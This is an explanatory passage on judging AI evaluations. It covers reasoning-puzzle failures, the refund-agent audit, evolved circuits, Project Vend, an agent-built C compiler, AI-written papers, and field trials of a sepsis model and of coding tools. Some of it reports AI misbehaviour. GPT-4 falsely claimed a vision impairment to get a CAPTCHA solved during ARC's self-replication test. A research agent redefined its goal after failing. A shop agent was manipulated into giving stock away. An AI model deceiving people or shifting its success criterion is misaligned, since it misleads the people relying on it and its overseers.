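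- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
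- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and eventually reached almost zero. On Tower of Hanoi this began at seven or eight discs. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

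*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the researchers had marked models as failing these puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models stopped early on Tower of Hanoi to avoid a very long answer. One model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

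The objection about River Crossing was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and added that their models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes just 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on solvable puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The failures at three pairs therefore can't be due to a general limit of reasoning models.

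The objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimated about ten tokens per move, so a solution for 12 discs would fit within the models' 64,000-token limit. He acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine discs, well below that limit, and suggested that they had stopped early even though they had room to continue. But if a model only stopped early, the moves it did list should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move on the eight-disc puzzle came at around move 40 of 255.

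Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more discs. They ran only ten trials for each puzzle size, but a limit on output length can't easily explain these failures.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This suggests that the models knew the method, though they may have remembered a well-known program. It doesn't show that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves. But the program is a good answer for someone who only wants the puzzle solved.

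*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes later tests in which the prompt gave the models a simple rule for every move, and accuracy still collapsed. The pattern fitted an accumulation of small errors better than a failure of reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 moves right in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

These errors don't have to come from randomness in how models choose words. When Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness from DeepSeek-R1, it did slightly worse. The cause of failure also differs between puzzles. According to *LEAD* (2026), o4-mini usually failed at Tower of Hanoi by choosing the wrong move. In Checker Jumping, it more often chose a valid move but then wrote down the new row incorrectly, especially when the row contained a long block of one colour.

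*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into many small steps. The system solved the 20-disc version, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. One model working alone might still fail, but the result is strong evidence against a fixed limit on what systems built from such models can do.

Several reasoning models from 2025 could not write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions correctly even when they had room to. That finding has held up, but the River Crossing results for six or more pairs have not. The claim about fundamental barriers went further than the evidence, because neither a long list of moves nor an unsolvable puzzle is a good test of whether a model can reason.

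### Consistent errors and scatter

Running the same request many times shows whether an agent makes the same mistake every time or different mistakes on different runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a consistent part, called bias, and a part that changes between runs, called variance. The study calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when all the error comes from variance.

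For a request that the agent passes with probability p, the formula becomes:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Suppose the refund agent passes a request in 24 of 30 runs, so p is 0.8. The error is 0.20, of which 0.04 is bias and 0.16, or 80%, is variance. If the agent fails all 30 runs, the error is 1 and all of it is bias. This version uses only passes and failures, so an agent that paid a different wrong sum each time would count as perfectly consistent. The shop should therefore also compare the decisions themselves.

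Consistent errors often have an identifiable cause, such as a misread rule, a missing tool or a faulty task. Errors that vary between runs are sometimes easier to reduce without knowing the cause. The shop could have the agent decide each request three times before paying anything, and send the case to staff if the decisions differ. Repeating the decision won't help with a rule the agent always misreads, because all three decisions will be wrong in the same way.

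Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. The shop might manage with fewer, but five runs can mislead. An agent that passes a request 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five, which would make its failures look completely consistent.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Scatter made up more of the models' error when they reasoned or acted for longer. Models reason for longer partly because some questions are harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs still had more scatter, though accuracy differed little.

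This is not a reason for evaluators to cut reasoning short, because a long run may be a sign that the model is already confused, and giving models larger reasoning budgets reduced the share of error due to scatter. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share due to scatter stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of future AI will sometimes look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but this is a long extrapolation from models released in 2025 and tasks with known answers.

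### Auditing the refund agent in both directions

Senior staff now read the logs of all 60 failed requests, and trace each failure to its cause. The figures are again invented.

| Cause | Requests | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome was right, but the checker rejected it | 7 | Becomes a pass |
| The task was broken | 15 | Leaves the test |
| The run timed out | 10 | 6 pass when rerun with more time, and 4 fail again |
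| The agent made a mistake | 28 | Remains a failure |

The staff call a task broken only if the expected answer is wrong, or if the test removed or changed something the agent would have had at work. A messy file doesn't make a task broken, because the shop's real files are messy too.

After these corrections, the agent has 140 + 7 + 6 = 153 passes. Removing the broken tasks leaves 185 requests, so its score rises from 70% to 83%. Each correction is reasonable, but so far all of them have raised the agent's score, because the staff have looked only at requests it failed.

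The staff therefore read the 140 passes too. They find no more broken tasks, but 14 of the passes should have been marked as failures. In some the agent paid the wrong sum, and in others it told the customer to expect money that it never sent. Removing these leaves 139 passes out of 185, or 75%. The agent now has 46 failures: the 28 that were obvious at first, the 14 false passes, and the four time-outs that failed again.

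Before any reruns, 126 of the accepted outcomes and seven of the rejected ones were right. That total, 133 of 200, agrees with the earlier correction for the checker's mistakes. The correction couldn't detect broken tasks or show what the agent would have done with more time.

The six successful reruns should count only if the shop will allow that much time in actual use. With the old limit, the score is 133 of 185, or 72%. The staff should also rerun the ten time-outs at the old limit, in case some pass without the extra time.

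To keep the audit fair, the staff should receive all 200 logs in random order, with the checker's decisions hidden. If that is too much work, they could read every failure and a random sample of the passes. A sample of 40 passes would probably include about four of the 14 false passes, enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it precisely.

At 75%, the agent still misses the threshold by a wide margin, so the audit mainly changes what the vendor needs to repair. If any of the 14 false passes included a payment outside the policy, the agent also broke the shop's absolute limit.

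The shop should also try to repair the 15 broken tasks and run them again rather than leave them out. If most of them concern disputed deliveries, the remaining 185 tasks contain too few such disputes, and 75% may be too high for the requests customers actually send.

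## When a failed task yields interesting output

The refund agent scores 75%, which fails the shop's test. But while reading its logs, the senior staff notice that the agent noted that several leaking kettles came from the same production batch. The shop's buyers would like to hear about bad batches early, so they ask whether the agent could warn them. The manager who commissioned the agent is delighted, because this sounds much better than a score of 75%.

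The shop now has to judge both the refunds and the notes, and its interest in the notes could easily make it too lenient about the refunds. Researchers have faced the same problem with an electronic circuit, a small store, a compiler and two research papers.

### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. Engineers usually set its timing with a capacitor, which stores charge, but large capacitors are hard to put on a chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to produce an oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors.

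He used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates a population of designs, scores each one, and makes new designs by combining and altering the best. A computer set up each design on a board of programmable switches and measured what the real circuit did. The target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was:

score = a + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − distance from target)

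Here a is the average strength of the signal and k is a constant. The computer took 20 measurements over 2 milliseconds, so a circuit scored well if its frequency stayed steady and close to the target for that long. A stronger signal also earned points, even if it was only noise. Layzell included this reward because random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, and the algorithm needed something to improve on at the start.

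Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

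These circuits failed as oscillators because the signal came from other equipment in the room. They were interesting because they had acquired a sensor that nobody designed. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had done this, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They argue that a simulation could hardly produce such a result, because its programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment a circuit can respond to. Bird and Layzell don't report testing how well the circuits worked as radios, for example whether they could pick out one signal from several.

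Even the oscillators that worked had problems. When the researchers swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The successful oscillators met the target in the laboratory, but a manufacturer would have needed to know whether they would work anywhere else.

Popular accounts concentrated on the radio. Boing Boing's 2002 headline was *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the story in much more detail, as one of 26 surprising results from AI research, but doesn't mention the ten working oscillators. A reader could conclude that the experiment had produced a radio instead of an oscillator, when it had produced both.

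### A store that gave its stock away

In June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small automated store in Anthropic's office. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks. It lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts. As an attempt to run a profitable store, the project failed.

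The second phase, which used newer models and more locations, went better, and Anthropic advertised a profit every week. But staff at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were trying to manipulate the agent, persuaded it to give all its products away. Whether this phase succeeded depends on the specification. Such an agent might do well running a store for friendly colleagues, but a store open to the public will eventually have customers who try to manipulate it too.

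In a third, harder phase, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a three-year lease on a physical store in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna's job includes hiring human employees, designing the brand and choosing what to sell. Kapoor and colleagues report no result because this phase had only just begun when they wrote.

The early losses were useful because they showed what somebody would have to fix before trusting such an agent with money. They are especially relevant to the refund shop, since an agent that grants a discount to anyone who argues for one might treat refunds the same way. Both the models and the locations changed between phases, so the improvement in profits doesn't show how much better the newer models were at running a store.

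### A compiler that still needed help from GCC

Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had a much more detailed specification for the C compiler that his Claude agents wrote. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), he explains that he wanted an optimising compiler, one that makes the programs it produces run efficiently. The agents had to write it from scratch, without relying on other software. It also had to be compatible with GCC, a widely used free compiler, and able to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

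Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it in parallel for two weeks, without internet access. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions. The table compares the result with the specification.

| Requirement | What the compiler could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the Linux kernel | Built a version of Linux that starts up on three families of processor | On x86, the family in most PCs, GCC had to compile the 16-bit code that starts the machine |
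| Work without other software | Needed only the standard library of Rust, the language the agents wrote it in | Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were unfinished and buggy |
| Be compatible with GCC | Passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and built large projects such as FFmpeg and SQLite | Failed to build some other projects |
| Produce efficient programs | Had optimisation settings | With all of them on, its programs were less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off |

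The 16-bit code was a definite failure. The agents' compiler could produce correct code, but it took up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32. Carlini tried hard to get the agents past this and several other limitations but did not fully succeed. New features often broke old ones, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

The agents didn't meet the whole specification, and anyone who needs a compiler for everyday work should use GCC. But they showed that a group of agents could write a large, complicated program that works on real software. Willison (2026) says that Chris Lattner, an outside compiler expert known for LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

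The agents wrote the compiler's code, but they had more human help than "from scratch" might suggest. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the software around the agents. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, he had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and left only a random selection to the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve one of those files, so different agents could look for different bugs. Few projects have a finished, reliable version of the product to compare against, so the result may not carry over to a program nobody has written before.

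### Two rejected research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The people who wrote each unpublished paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their findings.

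Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to powerful processors and the open web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"). They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a substantial new contribution and the dense writing.

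Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the human authors' early ones, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on an approach after five. Each agent could also consult a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

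Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. The personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this broad effect. Kirgis and colleagues call this result potentially interesting, but it didn't answer the research question, so the paper still failed.

### Recording the verdict before the discovery

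The shop should record its verdict on the refunds first. The agent got 75% of the sound requests right, below the 95% threshold, and its notes don't change either figure. If the shop discusses the notes first, people may start calling the refund test a pilot or an exploration, and the agent may stay in use for a job it does badly. Kirgis and colleagues' report on the two rejected papers is a good model. It presents the rejections as the main result and puts the findings that interested the reviewers under a separate heading.

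An unexpected result can also pass. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 surprising results from evolutionary algorithms. In one, researchers wanted a way for a simulated six-legged robot to walk with every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought it couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground. The algorithm found a way for the robot to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows, which met the requirement exactly. It would have been unfair to mark the result down because the researchers hadn't imagined it.

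The shop can then report the notes separately, as something that happened. It can say "The agent noticed that several leaking kettles came from one batch," which a buyer can check against the stock records. It doesn't yet have evidence for "The agent detects bad batches," which is a claim about how the agent usually performs. The report should also include the circumstances, since the agent may have noticed the batch only because a clerk had already written "third one this week" in the order file.

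Leaving out such circumstances can turn a modest result into a sensational one. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and keep itself running. When the model came up against a CAPTCHA, a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit solved it after the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher had suggested hiring someone, provided the account and relayed the messages, but as Dharna and colleagues point out, early press coverage made it look as if the model had hired the worker on its own initiative. The model came up with the lie itself, and that was worth reporting, but the Center concluded that GPT-4 couldn't reliably replicate itself.

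Next, the shop has to count all of the agent's attempts, including the failures. Suppose the agent's notes named 12 suspicious batches of kettles over the quarter, and the suppliers confirmed faults in three of them (these figures are invented). Someone who hears only about those three will think the agent is very good at spotting bad kettles. The full count shows that it was wrong three times out of four, and the shop also needs to know how many faulty batches it missed.

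Researchers often leave out such counts. According to Lehman and colleagues, academic papers conventionally present the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Their own collection can't show how common surprises are either, because they asked researchers to send in stories and picked from 90 submissions. Kirgis and colleagues do report that they ran the agents five times. Two of these were trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, and they considered the resulting papers too poor to send to the reviewers.

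Finally, if the buyers are still interested, they should state the new function and test it on new cases. For example, they might claim that at least half of the batches the agent names next quarter will turn out to be faulty. They can't use the old notes as the test, because they got the idea from those notes and already know which ones were right. They also need a baseline, such as a spreadsheet that counts returned kettles by batch. If the spreadsheet finds the same batches, the shop doesn't need an agent for this.

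Testing on fresh cases matters because an odd solution may depend on conditions nobody has noticed. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson that distinguished two tones perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of the particular chip. A second test on the same chip in the same room would not have revealed either dependence.

A failed project can lead to a discovery if someone follows up its results properly. Carole Knibbe, then a doctoral student, was using a computer model of evolution to study the order of genes, and got no reliable results. The only clear pattern was that the size of the simulated genomes depended on the mutation rate. She thought this was trivial until she mentioned it to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor. He pointed out that nobody had predicted such a pattern for the parts of the genome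 that don't code for proteins. Further work led to a general mathematical model of genome size, though the original question about gene order remained unanswered.

A new purpose may also need much less from the system than the old one. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003), published the year after the radio paper, presented the evolved radio as an example for artists who want interactive works that behave in new ways. An artwork that responds when a visitor's hand comes near doesn't need a steady 25 kHz signal.

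### Common mistakes in judging unexpected output

**Changing the criterion after seeing the output.** The agent in the data study had to design a detector. When its first attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about that instead. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few unsuccessful attempts don't show that every attempt would fail. This happened partly because the set-up required a paper and didn't allow the agent to give up, but people also change the criterion when a project disappoints them. If the refund shop's manager says after the test that the agent was always meant to be a quality-control tool, the shop can compare that with the claim it wrote beforehand.

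**Taking polish for correctness.** Both research agents supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. This is useful and makes a good impression, but the reviewers found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The size of an output can be just as misleading. In January 2026, hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents at the software company Cursor wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code in a week. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use.

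A demonstration may also hide which part of the work the system did. In Anthropic's demo video, the C compiler used GCC's assembler and linker. Carlini says so in his post, but people who only watched the video may not have known.

Noticing the flaws in polished output often takes an expert. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that inferred the arrangement of underground rocks from the echoes of explosions. Its solutions scored very well on a measure geologists commonly use, but a specialist said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them, because they showed rocks lying in chaotic, unnatural piles.

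**Showing the best of many attempts.** AI systems can write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many to conferences and announce only the ones that get in. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance and the decisions were independent, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Chance plays a large part in these decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

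An acceptance is much easier to interpret when readers know how many papers were submitted. In 2025, the developers of a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Three submissions are weak evidence about the system's usual success rate, but readers who know about the other two won't assume that every paper succeeded.

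One failure doesn't show that an ability is absent. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts will fail the first one 70% of the time. A failure may also come from the set-up, or apply only to one generation of models. For example, Carlini also gave the C compiler project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Within months, the next version, Opus 4.6, wrote one that compiled the Linux kernel.

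The same caution applies to the rejected papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data study with GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's own scaffold, and most of the problems recurred. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, though it found a real dataset to work with, whereas the earlier agents had mostly used artificial examples. The repetition makes it less likely that the first scaffold caused the failures. Still, two research questions and two models are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

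Experts can also be too pessimistic. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but that didn't happen. The group gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither paper did.

An amusing error can be misleading evidence about a model's general ability. During the compiler project, one of the Claude agents accidentally shut down the program that was running it, which ended its own session. The same group of agents produced a compiler that can build Linux, so the error doesn't prove that the model has no idea what it's doing.

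The free products in Project Vend are more informative, if interpreted correctly. They show that determined customers could talk the agent into ruinous decisions, which is a serious fault in a shopkeeper. They aren't evidence that it was bad at choosing stock, and they are even less useful for judging how well Claude would write a compiler. Amusing errors also spread more widely than dull ones, even though a dull error, such as ordering slightly too many drinks every week, may cost a store more over a year than one memorable giveaway.

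### Early warning or publicity?

People who defend these demonstrations say they show what AI systems may soon do cheaply and routinely, even if the work now takes $20,000 and two weeks of an expert's attention. Kapoor and colleagues argue that early evidence gives companies and governments time to prepare. Carlini also wanted the compiler to show what models could "just barely achieve", as a guide to what they would later do reliably.

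Critics can answer that many demonstrations are advertising. A company picks the task, provides the help, decides when to stop and chooses whether to publish. It announces a success as a breakthrough, describes the impressive half of a partial success, and may never mention a complete failure. Someone who sees only the published results can't tell a system that succeeds often from one that succeeded once in 50 tries.

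In February 2026, OpenAI's Derrick Choi had GPT-5.3 Codex work on a design tool for 25 hours, and it wrote 35,000 lines of code. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Choi praised the agent's planning and checking in his account but didn't seriously analyse what the finished tool could and couldn't do. Without a statement of what the tool had to do, it's hard to see what result would have counted as a failure.

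The same month, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rewrite the popular web framework Next.js. According to the announcement, the new version covered 94% of the original and cost $1,100. The 94% figure is at least specific enough to be proven wrong. Outsiders found persistent security problems in the new version. They also pointed out that the agent had relied heavily on tests and software that people had already written, so a project without those might go much worse.

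The C compiler holds up better because Carlini wrote the specification first, earlier models had failed it, and he published both the code and a list of what didn't work. Anthropic still had a commercial interest in the result, since the project showed off a new model. That is a reason for other people to test the compiler, which anyone can download and run, but not a reason to ignore it.

Project Vend could fail too, because a store either makes money or loses it. Anthropic's first attempt is publicly known to have lost money, so the charge that such demonstrations always succeed doesn't apply. The weekly profits of the second phase are harder to rely on, because they are the company's own claim and because an agent that makes a steady profit until somebody asks it to give everything away may not be profitable over a longer period.

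Sceptics can have an interest in the outcome too. Some of the core team behind the rejected papers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their design and interpretation. They took several precautions, such as including collaborators who disagreed with them and recording predictions beforehand. They also released the reviews and most of the records, except for the logs and the agent's paper from the study that was still unpublished. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, both of which could have made them harsher. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, so correcting for even a fairly large bias would not have got either accepted.

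A publicized success is still a success, as long as the account is honest about any human help. But if a company publishes only its successes, readers can't tell how often its system fails. A developer who wants people to treat a demonstration as a test could announce the task and the criterion for success before the run, then publish the result either way.

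## Checking the verdict in real use

The refund agent failed its test, getting 75% correct when 95% was required. The shop needs more than this score to decide what to do with the agent, because the test covered the agent's decisions and little of what happens around them. In ordinary use, new kinds of customers write in, staff may read the agent's output and act on it, and other people may handle the refund before the money arrives.

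A system can do well on tests and still disappoint at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The reverse can also happen, since an agent that often fails may still save people time.

Evaluators can find out how a system does at work in three main ways:

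| Method | What the evaluator does | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation at a new site | Runs the system on cases from a place that had no part in building it | Whether its accuracy carries over to other people and other records | Whether anyone acts on the output, and whether acting on it helps |
| Randomised trial with users | Lets chance decide who uses the system, or for which tasks | Whether people do better with it than without it | People who refuse to take part, and effects on later stages of the work |
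| Measurement of final results | Counts what reaches the customer, such as finished products | Whether a gain survives all the later steps | The cause, if other things changed at the same time |

### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

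They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

The model failed on a new population. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so Michigan's figure doesn't describe every hospital either.

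The model's design may have caused part of the trouble. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may be correct but too late to help.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong and colleagues studied it over 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems, while the first version scored patients silently. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results roughly agreed with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

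The sites still differed too much for one hospital to use another's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting.

Even a fairly accurate model raises many false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. In the Michigan data, about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. An alert set to catch 60% of cases would flag about 25 of those 41, but it would also flag 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people. About 13% of the flagged patients would have sepsis, so staff would deal with six or seven false alarms for each real one.

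The AUC also leaves some patients out. Without a blood count, the second version doesn't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. At Michigan, that removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

The study has other limits. It identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and lab cultures, so it missed cases that nobody treated. The alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. And the researchers didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives, which would require comparing patients' outcomes with and without them.

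### Medical advice that people couldn't use

An Oxford-led trial tested whether accurate models help the people who consult them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

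On average, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The failure was in the conversation. People often left out details the model needed, and they didn't always pick up on its correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict how badly the human participants would do, much as simulated shoppers gave a misleading picture of customer-service agents.

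The conversation explains only some of the participants' errors. Participants scored about 60 percentage points lower than the models alone at naming conditions, but only about 12 points lower at choosing an action. The models alone chose the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten, so people who followed their advice perfectly would still often have done the wrong thing.

The participants weren't ill, so the results may not hold for real patients. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the written description doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the model's reply carefully. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. These are reasons to repeat the trial with current models. A high score on the written cases can't replace a new trial, because the models in the first trial already had high scores.

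### Developers who expected to be faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of AI coding tools. It involved 16 expert developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

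The researchers calculated the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. But those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. Correcting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%. A company that had only asked its developers would have concluded that the tools were working well.

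Screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers (4% of their time), and check and clean up the AI's output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

The time spent checking is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the developers were too optimistic about AI, had experience with their projects that it lacked, and relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, which made them harder for the AI. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they had too few tasks to measure each cause separately.

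The sample was small, at sixteen developers, and they reported their own working times. The result also doesn't apply to beginners or people starting a new project. Earlier experiments had found that AI made people faster on artificial tasks. Both findings can be correct, since an expert who already knows the code has less to gain.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

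The researchers believe these figures are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30–50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work by hand.

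Time became difficult to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it wasn't clear how many minutes they spent on each task. Others didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. That fits what developers told METR, but the trial alone is weak evidence for it.

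METR has since tried other methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4 to 2-fold increase in value, depending on the question. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project.

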